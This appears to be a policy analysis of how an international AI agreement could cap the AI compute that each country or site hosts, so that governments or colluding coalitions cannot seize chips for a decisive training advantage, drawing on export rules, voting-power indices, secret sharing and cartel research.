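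Automated research does not fit the absolute test neatly because it has no final run whose length anyone can calculate. Results accumulate, and the AI researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever spending more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a single run, but that he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A limit based only on the largest training run would miss much of what a seizer could do with the seized chips.

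Better data would help negotiators judge the risk of a decisive seizure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how laboratories divide their compute. If a leading laboratory uses most of its chips for experiments rather than final training runs, a host that seizes a comparable number could copy the whole research programme, provided it also has the models and the staff.

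A seizer could also use the compute for research outside AI. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first deployment, navies might have sensors they had not expected for many decades. A seizer would need years to gain this kind of advantage, so other states would have time to respond if they had enough chips to keep up.

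### Why a hidden project is slower than an open seizure

Plan A's designers have tried to estimate what a country could do with a small share of the world's compute, though they modeled a secret project rather than a seizure. In their model, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both the diversion and the American effort to detect it are competent. They estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

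In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The planners' median was 1.5 million before they allowed for the chance of detection, and one branch of the scenario assumes 500,000. Chip tracing goes a little better in the narrative. Hamamoto reports that investigators in the story cannot trace about 1% of chip sales at first, and that half of those chips later turn up in data centres found by satellite.

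By the formula, 1.5 million H100e could repeat the Grok 4 run in ten days. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. The second estimate is much longer because building a system far beyond Grok 4 takes a long series of experiments, and a hidden project would have few chips for them.

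A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are doing AI research in 2029. Suppose that an intelligence explosion using all 100 million would take a year. A hidden project with 3 million H100e, or 1.5% of the world total, would have about 33 times fewer. Forethought's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, so the project would need about 12 years. A host that openly seized 20% of the world's chips would need about two years, and one that seized half would need one. By 2034, a host with 10% of the scenario's 60 billion H100e would need about three weeks. These figures extrapolate from a guess over a very wide range, but they show that the decade estimated for a hidden project is a poor guide to how long a host would need after a large seizure.

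The decade also depends on how fast algorithms improve and spread. Plan A gets most of its progress from adding chips and holds back improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. If algorithms improve faster than planned, the hidden project needs less time. Plan A also requires researchers to publish nearly all their work, so a secret laboratory could read about any advance. A commenter in the thread started by backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects are easier than the planners had modelled, and that the pause could not last as long.

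A host that seizes a data centre openly avoids most of the difficulties of a hidden project. It does not have to smuggle chips or disguise their demand for power. It can recruit openly, and it starts with a working data centre and perhaps a frontier model. Kokotajlo argues in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored projects. That argument does not apply to an open seizure, because the host has taken over some of the monitored projects.

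A government that seizes chips openly has little time to use them, because the seizure alerts every other government on the first day. A secret project can run for years if nobody finds it. Inspectors therefore need to worry about what a small number of hidden chips could do over many years, and what a large number of declared chips could do in a few weeks.

A determined government could finish its AI research in secret before seizing any chips. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, a commenter described a country that secretly builds a smarter AI, moves a few percent of the world's declared chips out of easy reach of bombs, and then runs the new AI on them. The slow research would be over before anyone raised the alarm. A host that prepared this way could gain a decisive lead even if it couldn't finish a frontier training run within the response time, because it would already have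 the model it wanted to run.

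## Setting caps for each country and each site

Negotiators can turn the absolute test into a country cap. They first have to settle how large the dangerous training run is and how long other states need to respond. Rearranging the training-time formula then gives the largest number of chips that a host can hold without being able to finish the run in time:

*N* = *C* / (*p* × *u* × *R*)

Here *N* is the cap, *C* the FLOP in the dangerous run, *p* the peak speed of one chip, *u* the utilisation and *R* the response time in seconds. The caps below are illustrative calculations.

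Suppose the dangerous run is as large as Grok 4's, about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and other states need 90 days to respond. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1×10<sup>21</sup> useful FLOP in 90 days, so the cap per host is about 160,000 H100e. A pool of 10 million H100e would need 63 hosts.

Ten million is a modest size for a pool. Broadcom alone shipped a fifth of that in the third quarter of 2026, and Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The table gives the caps for other runs and response times.

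| Dangerous run | FLOP | Cap in H100e, 7-day response | Cap, 30-day response | Cap, 90-day response | Hosts for a pool of 10 million (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the MIRI draft | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4,100 | 960 | 320 | about 31,000 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 410,000 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 312 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 2.1 million | 480,000 | 160,000 | 63 |
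| One guess for Anthropic's next large model | 1.5×10<sup>27</sup> | 6.2 million | 1.4 million | 480,000 | 21 |
| Possible US national project | 2×10<sup>29</sup> | 830 million | 190 million | 64 million | 1 |

The choice of *C* affects the cap far more than anything else in the formula. If a run must reach 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to be dangerous, one country could safely host the whole pool, but if 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is enough, the pool would need more hosts than there are countries. Cutting the response time from 90 days to 30 triples the cap.

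Utilisation makes a smaller difference. With the 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, the Grok 4 cap falls from 160,000 to about 64,000 H100e, and the pool needs 156 hosts.

If a government could use only a fraction *f* of the chips it seized, the cap could be raised by dividing it by *f*. With the earlier example of *f* = 0.54, the cap rises to about 300,000 H100e and the pool needs 34 hosts. Relying on this higher cap would be risky, because a government planning a seizure can first train its own engineers and stock up on spare parts. Negotiators also can't measure *f* in advance, so the prudent value is 1.

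Locks on the chips should be counted in the response time instead. If they would hold for 30 of the 90 days, the seizer can compute for only 60 days, and the cap rises to about 240,000.

### How better training methods lower the cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model to a given level have historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. If *C* falls at that rate, the cap of 160,000 H100e drops to about 54,000 after one year and 18,000 after two. The pool of 10 million would then need 187 hosts after one year and 560 after two, but the United Nations has only 193 members.

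Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for training 7.2-fold on its own. A similar advance would cut the cap to about 22,000 H100e at once, possibly with little warning. The MIRI draft restricts research into training methods partly because such progress shrinks the clusters that inspectors have to watch. A country cap would depend just as heavily on those restrictions.

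The draft's own training limits would produce unworkably low caps. Setting *C* to the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow each country about 320 H100e, fewer than any useful data centre holds. The draft's stricter ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement, would allow 32.

A host could break a training limit without gaining a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves room for the methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. A host that seized almost any data centre could exceed the limit before anyone responded. No realistic amount of dispersal would prevent that; it can only deny the host time for a much larger run. Negotiators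 would therefore need a separate estimate of how large a run they fear, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

*C* can also rise. Newer models have already overtaken Grok 4, so a government that repeated its training run today would gain little. If an agreement lets everyone's models improve, as Plan A does, the dangerous run is the one that would give the seizer a better model than other countries already have. If the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, the cap would rise from 160,000 to 800,000 H100e in a year. Anthropic's fairly small training runs of 2026 are a reason not to rely on such growth. Under a freeze like the one in the MIRI draft, nothing would push *C* up, so the cap can only stay level or fall.

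### A fixed number or a share of the pool

A cap in H100e addresses the absolute test, and a cap as a percentage of the pool addresses the relative test. An agreement could apply both and hold each country to the lower one. With caps of 160,000 H100e and 10%, the percentage cap would be lower in any pool smaller than 1.6 million H100e, and the fixed cap would be lower in any larger pool.

As the pool grows, even a host with a small share can hold enough compute for a large training run. Twenty equal hosts would each have 5% of a pool of 10 million H100e, far short of a commanding share, but that 5% would be 500,000 H100e, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days. In Plan A's scenario, the world has 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If that stock were divided equally among the same twenty hosts, each could in theory finish the run in 35 hours. Keeping every host below 160,000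 H100e would take more than 1,200 hosts.

Negotiators who could recruit only twenty hosts would have to choose among three compromises. They could limit the pool to 3.2 million H100e and retire a large part of the world's chips. They could keep 10 million and prepare a response that works within 29 days. Or they could accept that each host will be able to finish a run of this size, and rely on the other nineteen having 95% of the chips. The last option protects the other hosts only if they can start using their own chips before the seizer's lead becomes too large.

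### The American caps of 2025

The United States has already written country limits for AI chips, though for a different purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American chips without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. One H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so each country's allocation was roughly 50,000 H100e. Governments that gave the US government assurances about security could receive up to twice as much.

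The rule also barred any trusted company based in the United States or the allied countries from placing more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, or more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The 7% limit would not have stopped a company from concentrating its foreign chips in a single allied country, such as Japan.

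The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the purposes of the US AI Diffusion Framework as keeping frontier training at home, keeping powerful AI away from adversaries and having the world's AI run on American technology. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim for the middle group of countries as keeping them at least a generation behind the frontier. Protection against a host government was a minor concern. The security guidelines for approved data centres required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", which left the problem to the companies.

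The 50% home share sets a minimum for the country with the most chips, whereas dispersing compute to guard against seizure requires a maximum. The American government was trying to limit what others could do with the chips and had no reason to protect anyone against itself. China would not sign an agreement that lacked this protection.

A country could also hold far more than its national allocation. Companies that met the security standards could each install up to 320,000 H100e in a country by 2027, and the U.S. Department of Commerce did not count these towards the country's 50,000. It also did not count chips exported before 2025 or orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips. A country with two approved national companies and one large American cloud provider might have hosted a million H100e within the rules, and its government could have seized them all.

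### Carnegie's threshold for the Gulf

In May 2025, as the Trump administration negotiated chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace assessed the risks of sales of different sizes in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They wrote that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. More than a million for one company by 2027, as in a deal then under discussion with the Emirati company G42, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

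These thresholds concern who can compete at the frontier, so they would have to rise as leading companies built larger data centres. The table compares the thresholds and the American limits with the Grok 4 run, using illustrative times calculated at 40% utilisation.

| Limit or threshold | H100e | Time for 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Basic country allocation, 2025–27 | 50,000 | 9.5 months |
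| Allocation with government assurances | 100,000 | 145 days |
| One approved national company, 2027 | 320,000 | 45 days |
| Carnegie: on track for frontier-scale sites | 400,000 | 36 days |
| Carnegie: possible world's largest cluster | 1,000,000 | 14 days |

With a 90-day response, the basic allocation would pass the absolute test for this run, but the allowance for a single approved company would not. A Gulf state just below Carnegie's lower threshold would have two and a half times the cap of 160,000.

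Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also considered the risk that a government would combine its companies' chips to build one large model. They thought that nationalising and combining existing data centres would be difficult, and that dividing the chips among several companies would reduce the risk. Still, they saw it as a reason to limit the total as well. For a seizure cap, the total matters more than how the chips are divided, because a government willing to expel foreign inspectors can probably overrule its own companies.

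Their main tool for enforcing a deal was the threat to refuse future export licences, since chips need replacing after three to five years. That threat gives a host good reason not to cheat slowly, but it is weak against a government that expects to finish within three months.

### Why the country caps were withdrawn

The country allocations never took full effect. In May 2025, after industry and American partners protested, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and promised a better replacement, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*.

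CSIS thought the worst damage would be to American influence. Poland and the Baltic states were outside the top group despite their strong support for American security policy. Malaysia stood to lose most. Analysts had expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. CSIS expected countries in the middle group to resent a system that deliberately kept them behind, and it expected some to develop AI technology that did not depend on the United States.

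A cap on how much compute any one country could seize would be easier to defend if it applied equally to every country, because it would not rank governments by how much Washington trusts them. An equal cap would still stop a country like Malaysia from building as much as it wanted. The United States and China would lose the most, because they have the most chips to give up.

CSIS also objected that an allocation fixed in computing power covers fewer chips as each chip gets faster. The computing power of 50,000 H100s equals that of about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. This is a disadvantage for a country that wants to keep up with the frontier, but a cap meant to protect against seizure should work this way, because the time needed for a training run depends on total computing power, not the number of chips.

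The replacement that the Trump administration considered would have set conditions according to the size of a purchase, with no maximum. Tom's Hardware reports that purchases of up to 1,000 GB300-class chips would have had a simplified process, and larger purchases would have needed a licence. At 200,000 chips, or roughly 760,000 H100e, buyers would also have had to invest in American data centres and might have had to accept inspections.

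According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies. In the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) reports that the country quotas are gone and welcomes the change, arguing that rationing had driven allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States.

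The exemption for American companies makes sense if the worry is that chips will end up in China, since Washington can punish an American owner. It would be a mistake in a cap meant to guard against seizure, because the Malaysian army could take over an American-owned data centre in Malaysia as easily as a Malaysian-owned one.

### Which chips count towards the cap

A seizure cap should count every chip on a country's territory, regardless of who owns or rents it. Chips that a country's companies rent abroad should count towards the cap of the country where the chips are located, because foreign governments could cut off remote access on the day of a seizure.

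Some chips will be outside the pool. The MIRI draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, and a government that abandons the agreement could requisition those too. A thousand such clusters would add up to 16,000 H100e, a tenth of the 160,000 cap. If Kokotajlo is right that about 99% of the useful computing power is in large data centres, leaving these clusters out of the count is a tolerable error for most countries. Secret stockpiles are harder to allow for, and a country suspected of having one should probably get a lower cap on its declared chips.

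Military and intelligence data centres would also have to count toward the caps. Scher and colleagues propose less intrusive monitoring for sensitive sites, partly to make the agreement acceptable. Inspectors could verify the number of chips there without examining the work being done.

The two precedents treat broken chips differently. The MIRI draft counts a defective chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, whereas the Diffusion Rule removed lost and damaged chips from an approved national company's total. The MIRI draft's stricter rule suits a seizure cap better, because otherwise a host could report working chips as broken and import replacements.

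A host's chip factories add to the compute it can use during the response time. Suppose they can deliver 10,000 H100e a month after a seizure. Over 90 days they produce 30,000, but each chip is available for only half that time on average, so together they do as much work as 15,000 chips available from the start. If the host is also thought to have 20,000 hidden H100e, its cap on pooled chips falls from 160,000 to 125,000. A host that could make about 107,000 H100e a month without foreign help would reach the limit with no pooled chips.

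Few countries could keep making AI chips alone. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, and that one company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography. Other governments could cut off those supplies after a seizure, though the host might have parts in stock. China is developing its own supply chain, so its factories should count for more in the calculation than those of a country that depends on imports.

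Chip factories matter even more under the relative test, because in a long contest a country that seizes compute and can make chips keeps increasing its share. Under the MIRI draft, chip transfers between members are normally approved, but transfers of chipmaking equipment need the consent of the whole Executive Council, the coalition's governing body. Scher and colleagues worried that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. The same rule would help prevent a country from outgrowing its cap by making its own chips.

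### What a site cap adds

A site cap limits how many chips someone gets by seizing a single site, as a rebellious army unit, an invading neighbour or the company running the building might. With a cap of 40,000 H100e, one site would need about a year for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A site cap does not reduce the number of chips the host government gets if it seizes every data centre on its territory.

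A site cap also makes a full seizure harder. A host with 160,000 H100e would have to take over at least four sites at about the same time, and a delay at any one could give staff time to disable equipment or delete model weights. After a seizure, the slower links between sites would hinder a single large training run, but they would hinder automated research much less.

Existing data centres would exceed such a cap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported in May 2025 that xAI's largest site had around 200,000 H100s, more than the illustrative cap for a whole country. The company planned to install up to a million GB200 chips there, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s.

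The agreement would also need to define a site. Otherwise an operator could put up five neighbouring buildings and declare each separately. The American rule of November 2026 offers one definition. It requires a licence to supply chips for a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100e. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The MIRI draft defines a cluster similarly and sets the threshold for a fast network at 25 gigabits a second between machines.

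Defining a site by its network connections works while inspectors are present, but after a seizure the host could lay new cables between neighbouring buildings. A site cap should therefore also set a minimum distance between sites. Buildings on the same campus would count as one site even if they were not connected.

### Who revises the cap

Negotiators will have to change the caps they choose as training methods and response plans improve. The Diffusion Rule provided for an annual review by the Commerce Department with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. This was simple because one government set the limits for everyone else. Changing the caps in an international agreement would need the consent of countries that stood to lose chips.

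Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change training limits and the size of monitored clusters immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each council member has a veto. If country caps followed the same procedure, each of the two largest hosts could block a reduction in its own cap.

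A better arrangement would make reductions automatic. The treaty could contain the formula and a schedule under which the cap falls by, for example, two-thirds a year. The council could stop a reduction only by unanimous vote, so a single veto would keep the cap falling. The technical body could recommend a slower schedule when evidence showed that restrictions on research were working. The UN commission of 1947 also wanted location policy in the treaty, but a fixed number of chips would go out of date much sooner than a rule about atomic plants.

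Moving the chips would still be a serious problem. When the cap drops from 160,000 to 54,000 H100e, the 63 hosts in the first example have to give up about 6.6 million of their 10 million H100e. Some could go to the 124 additional hosts, if that many countries were willing and had the electricity, and the rest would have to be destroyed. Switching off the surplus would not be enough, because a seizer could switch it on again. Waiting for chips to wear out would be too slow. If chips last four years, a host that accepted no replacements would lose about a quarter of its stock in a year, far less than the required two-thirds.

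## How many hosts are needed if some may collude

A country cap limits what one government can seize, but several host governments could form a *seizing coalition* and combine the chips they seize. Under a 10% cap, three hosts could together seize up to 30% of the pool. Negotiators therefore have to decide how many colluding hosts the agreement should withstand. They also need a *danger line*, the share of the pool that would make a seizure decisive, which they can derive from the absolute and relative tests.

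Published proposals give little guidance on how many hosts are needed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. That draft doesn't specify a number of hosts. The host counts and probabilities below are illustrative calculations.

### Equal shares

Suppose that *n* hosts have equal shares of the pool and *k* of them collude. Together they hold *k*/*n* of the chips. To keep them below a danger line *q*, the agreement needs

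*n* > *k* / *q*

With a danger line of 20%, guarding against seizure by one host takes at least six hosts. Guarding against three hosts acting together takes at least 16.

| Danger line | Hosts needed against 1 seizer | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 21 | 31 | 51 |
| 20% | 6 | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The larger numbers would be hard to reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries. The clouds offered GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, in 30 of those countries. A pool would need 31 hosts to withstand three colluders at a 10% danger line.

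A fixed cap becomes stricter in the same way. In the earlier example, no host could hold more than 160,000 H100e, and a pool of 10 million needed 63 hosts. If three hosts could train one model across all their sites, their combined holdings would have to stay below 160,000, and the pool would need 188 hosts.

### Unequal shares

Real hosts would have unequal shares. Suppose that host A has 30% of the pool, B has 25%, C has 15%, and D, E and F have 10% each, and that a seizure is decisive above 40%. A *minimal seizing coalition* is a group that crosses the danger line but would fall short if any one member dropped out. This pool has twelve:

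| Members | Minimal seizing coalitions | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A+B | 55% |
| 2 | A+C | 45% |
| 3 | A+D+E, A+D+F, A+E+F | 50% |
| 3 | B+C+D, B+C+E, B+C+F | 50% |
| 3 | B+D+E, B+D+F, B+E+F | 45% |
| 4 | C+D+E+F | 45% |

Two colluding hosts are enough for a decisive seizure if one is A and the other is B or C. If the six hosts had equal shares, any two would hold only 33%, and a decisive seizure would take three. The number of hosts is therefore a poor guide to safety. A better check is to add up the shares from the largest down and count how many hosts it takes to cross the threshold for a decisive seizure. Six hosts with shares of 20, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 15% would pass this check against any pair.

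Moving even a few chips from E to D would create a third dangerous pair, because A and D together already have exactly 40%.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) presents a way to measure how much each member contributes to such coalitions. Shapley and Shubik were studying legislatures, and they warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias its designers never intended. To apply their method to a chip pool, suppose the hosts join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal host is the one whose chips carry the total over the danger line. If D joins first, then A, then C, the total goes from 10% to 40% to 55%, and C is pivotal. A host's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

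In *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), the lawyer John Banzhaf measured power slightly differently, by counting the combinations of other people's votes in which one voter could change the result. The title refers to his finding that a New York voter had 3.312 times as much power in presidential elections as a citizen in another part of the country. For chips, the equivalent is counting the combinations of other hosts that would cross the line only if a given host joined them.

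| Host | Share of chips | Pivotal orders (of 720) | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf combinations (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 216 | 30% | 16 |
| B | 25% | 180 | 25% | 14 |
| C | 15% | 108 | 15% | 8 |
| D, E and F, each | 10% | 72 | 10% | 6 |

Here each host's Shapley–Shubik index happens to equal its share of the pool, so by this measure no host has power out of proportion to its share. If the danger line is set at half the pool, A's index rises to 35% and those of D, E and F fall to about 8% each.

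A host's index can differ greatly from its share of the compute. If two hosts have 45% each, a third has 10%, and the danger line is half, any two hosts can cross it, so all three have an index of one-third. Shapley and Shubik noticed that small holders have extra power for their size when there are two equally large interests, and thought this made such an arrangement highly unstable. If three hosts have 30% each and a fourth has 10%, the fourth host's index is zero because adding its share never takes a group across the line.

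Inspectors would not spot such effects from a list of shares. Banzhaf describes a similar problem with New York county boards whose members had unequal numbers of votes. The state's highest court required the boards to submit a computer analysis of their plans because nobody could judge the plans' fairness just by reading them. An AI agreement could require its technical body to list the minimal seizing coalitions before approving any large new data centre.

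The list is more useful than the indices, which treat all orders or combinations as equally likely. Banzhaf defended this assumption for voting rules by arguing that nobody can say in advance which combinations will occur most often, though he acknowledged that a voter's actual influence may differ. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi criticize the approach in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The assumption is especially weak for host states, because some are known to be allies and others enemies.

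d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in *Measuring the power to monopolize*, adapted the Shapley value to a problem closer to seizure: how easily companies can band together to end competition in their industry. Their index for a whole industry depends on both the number and the size of the minimal winning coalitions. The unequal pool above has twelve such coalitions, two of them pairs. Six equal hosts would have twenty, all with three members. If every extra member made a plot a hundred times less likely, the unequal pool could still expect about ten times as many plots as the equal one, nearly all of them by the two pairs.

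### Splitting a secret and splitting a pool

Cryptographers have solved a similar-sounding problem. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method, called a threshold scheme, divides a secret number into *n* pieces so that any *k* pieces reveal it but *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

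In the simplest case, recovering the secret requires two pieces. The organiser draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each participant one point on the line as their piece. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. If recovery requires three pieces, the organiser uses a parabola, and larger numbers require more complicated curves. Participants can also receive different numbers of points. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's president can sign a cheque alone, while an ordinary executive needs two colleagues to sign as well.

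Dispersal has a similar purpose, since a host that wants a decisive share should need accomplices. But part of a chip pool is useful on its own, unlike part of a secret. If 16 hosts share 10 million H100e equally, one of them can repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 23 days, and two together can do it in under 12. Each extra accomplice shortens the run, with no sudden jump in capability at the danger line. Shamir's method also lets the organiser make stolen pieces worthless by issuing new pieces of the same secret, but there is no equivalent for stolen chips.

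Locks on the chips could make the two cases more alike. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in security processor. The processor would accept new operating rules only if every state in a group, or *k* of its *n* states, had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without valid rules would lock itself. Without the other states' signatures, a host that seized the chips would have little use for them until its engineers broke the locks.

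Once developed, such chips would make another kind of collusion possible. Aarne and Petrie point out that states with enough votes could adopt rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. If three powers share control and two must agree to extend the current rules, any two can threaten to let the rules expire unless the third meets their demands. Shamir recommends setting *n* to 2*k* − 1. With five signatories and three required signatures, for example, two hostile states can neither unlock the chips for themselves nor lock everyone else out.

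### The cost of adding hosts

Each new host is one more government that might seize its chips. Suppose each host has a 2% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one seizure is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 11% a year with 6 hosts and 28% with 16. Over ten years it is 70% with 6 hosts and 96% with 16. If the hosts hold equal shares, each seizure takes about 17% of the pool with 6 hosts and 6% with 16, and the average amount seized per year is 2% of the pool in both cases. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors become able to break an agreement.

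In exchange, very large losses become rarer. Losses would cross a danger line of 20% only if at least two of the 6 hosts, or four of the 16, seized their chips in the same year. If seizures are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 180 with 6 hosts and 1 in 4,200 with 16.

Adding hosts reduces the risk of a decisive seizure only once each host's share is too small to be decisive alone, and a smaller expansion can increase the risk. Suppose the pool is so large that seizing 5% of it would be decisive. With 6 hosts, the chance of a decisive seizure is 11% a year. With 20 hosts it rises to 33%, because each still holds 5%. With 21 hosts, every share is below 5%, and the chance falls to about 6.5%, the chance that two or more hosts seize their chips in the same year.

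### When seizures come together

Seizures would probably not be independent. News of a breakthrough in AI research, for example, could tempt many governments at once. Suppose that each host has a 1% chance of seizing its chips in nine years out of ten, and an 11% chance in the tenth, a crisis year. The average annual chance is still 2%.

| Yearly chance | 1 host | 6 hosts | 16 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
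| At least one seizure, independent | 2% | 11% | 28% |
| At least one seizure, with crisis years | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| Seizures of 20% or more in total, independent | 2% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Seizures of 20% or more in total, with crisis years | 2% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Increasing a pool from 6 hosts to 16 cuts the chance of a combined seizure above the danger line by a factor of about 24 without crisis years, but by a factor of less than 2 with them. The calculation counts all hosts that act in the same year as one coalition, so it overstates the danger when the seizers are enemies who would not share their chips.

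A great power can force a weaker neighbour into a coalition by threatening it, or can occupy its data centres. If a great power has 15% of the pool and three weak neighbours have 6% each, no host is above 20%, but one government may be able to take 33%. An invasion would give local staff some time to disable the chips, so it is a less reliable way to seize them than an agreement between governments. Negotiators should still count chips that a great power could easily take as partly belonging to that power.

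One seizure can also provoke others, because the remaining hosts may fear acting last. If each of the other 15 hosts had a 20% chance of following, three more would do so on average, taking a quarter of the pool out of the agreement. But if the four governments acted separately, each would hold only about 6% of the pool. The agreement might then collapse without giving any country a decisive lead. The American consultants of 1946 hoped strategic balance would provide the same protection.

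### Why collusion is difficult

The more hosts collude, the harder it is for them to keep their plan secret, agree on how to divide the gains and trust one another not to take the result for themselves.

A model by Aarne and Petrie helps show the effect of dividing the gains. Two rivals each assign a value of 1 to keeping an AI agreement and a higher value, *U*, to winning an AI race. Losing the race is worth nothing, and the race also carries a risk of catastrophe for both. Breaking the agreement pays only if

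*U* × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1

Suppose *U* is 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A government acting alone would need a better than 56% chance of winning. The model does not cover coalitions, but one can extend it by dividing the extra value of winning equally among the members. In a coalition of two, *U* falls to 1.5 for each member, and the threshold rises to 74%. In a coalition of four, *U* falls to 1.25 and the threshold rises to 89%. More partners also bring more chips, so a coalition still makes sense if the extra chips raise its chance of winning above the higher threshold.

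The partners may not be able to divide the gains as planned, because the government that hosts the final training run could refuse to share the trained model. If the model gives that government a decisive lead, the others may have no way to punish it.

Companies that fix prices face similar problems. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels and finds that their members have to coordinate, prevent cheating and keep outsiders from entering the market. In the standard theory, adding members reduces each company's share of the profits without reducing what it could gain by cheating. In practice, new competitors and bargaining disputes break up cartels more often than cheating does.

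Cartels nevertheless last about five years on average, although many break up in less than one. This is not very reassuring, because a coalition seizing the compute might need to last only through some months of planning and a few months of computing. Levenstein and Suslow also warn that their evidence is not from random samples. Some studies include only cartels that prosecutors caught, and nobody knows whether the undetected ones are similar.

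Cartel data from Connor (2011) give a rough idea of how large colluding groups become. Cartels with no known outside organiser averaged 4.7 members, with a median of 4, while those with outside support averaged 15.5, with a median of 11. Levenstein and Suslow likewise found that successful cartels in industries with many companies almost always relied on an industry association. If governments behaved like companies, an agreement with a 20% danger line would need 21 equal hosts to withstand four unaided colluders, and 56 to withstand eleven with an organiser. The comparison is loose, since the size of a cartel depends partly on how many companies the industry has. But it suggests that an alliance with a permanent headquarters and a habit of joint planning is more dangerous than the same number of unconnected states.

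Allies do not always keep their promises either. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* estimates that members honored about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, though a few closely related cases account for much of the decline. FFI's *Measuring alliance reliability* objects that such studies count only alliances that faced a war between states and leave out those that prevented one, so the sample is small and skewed.

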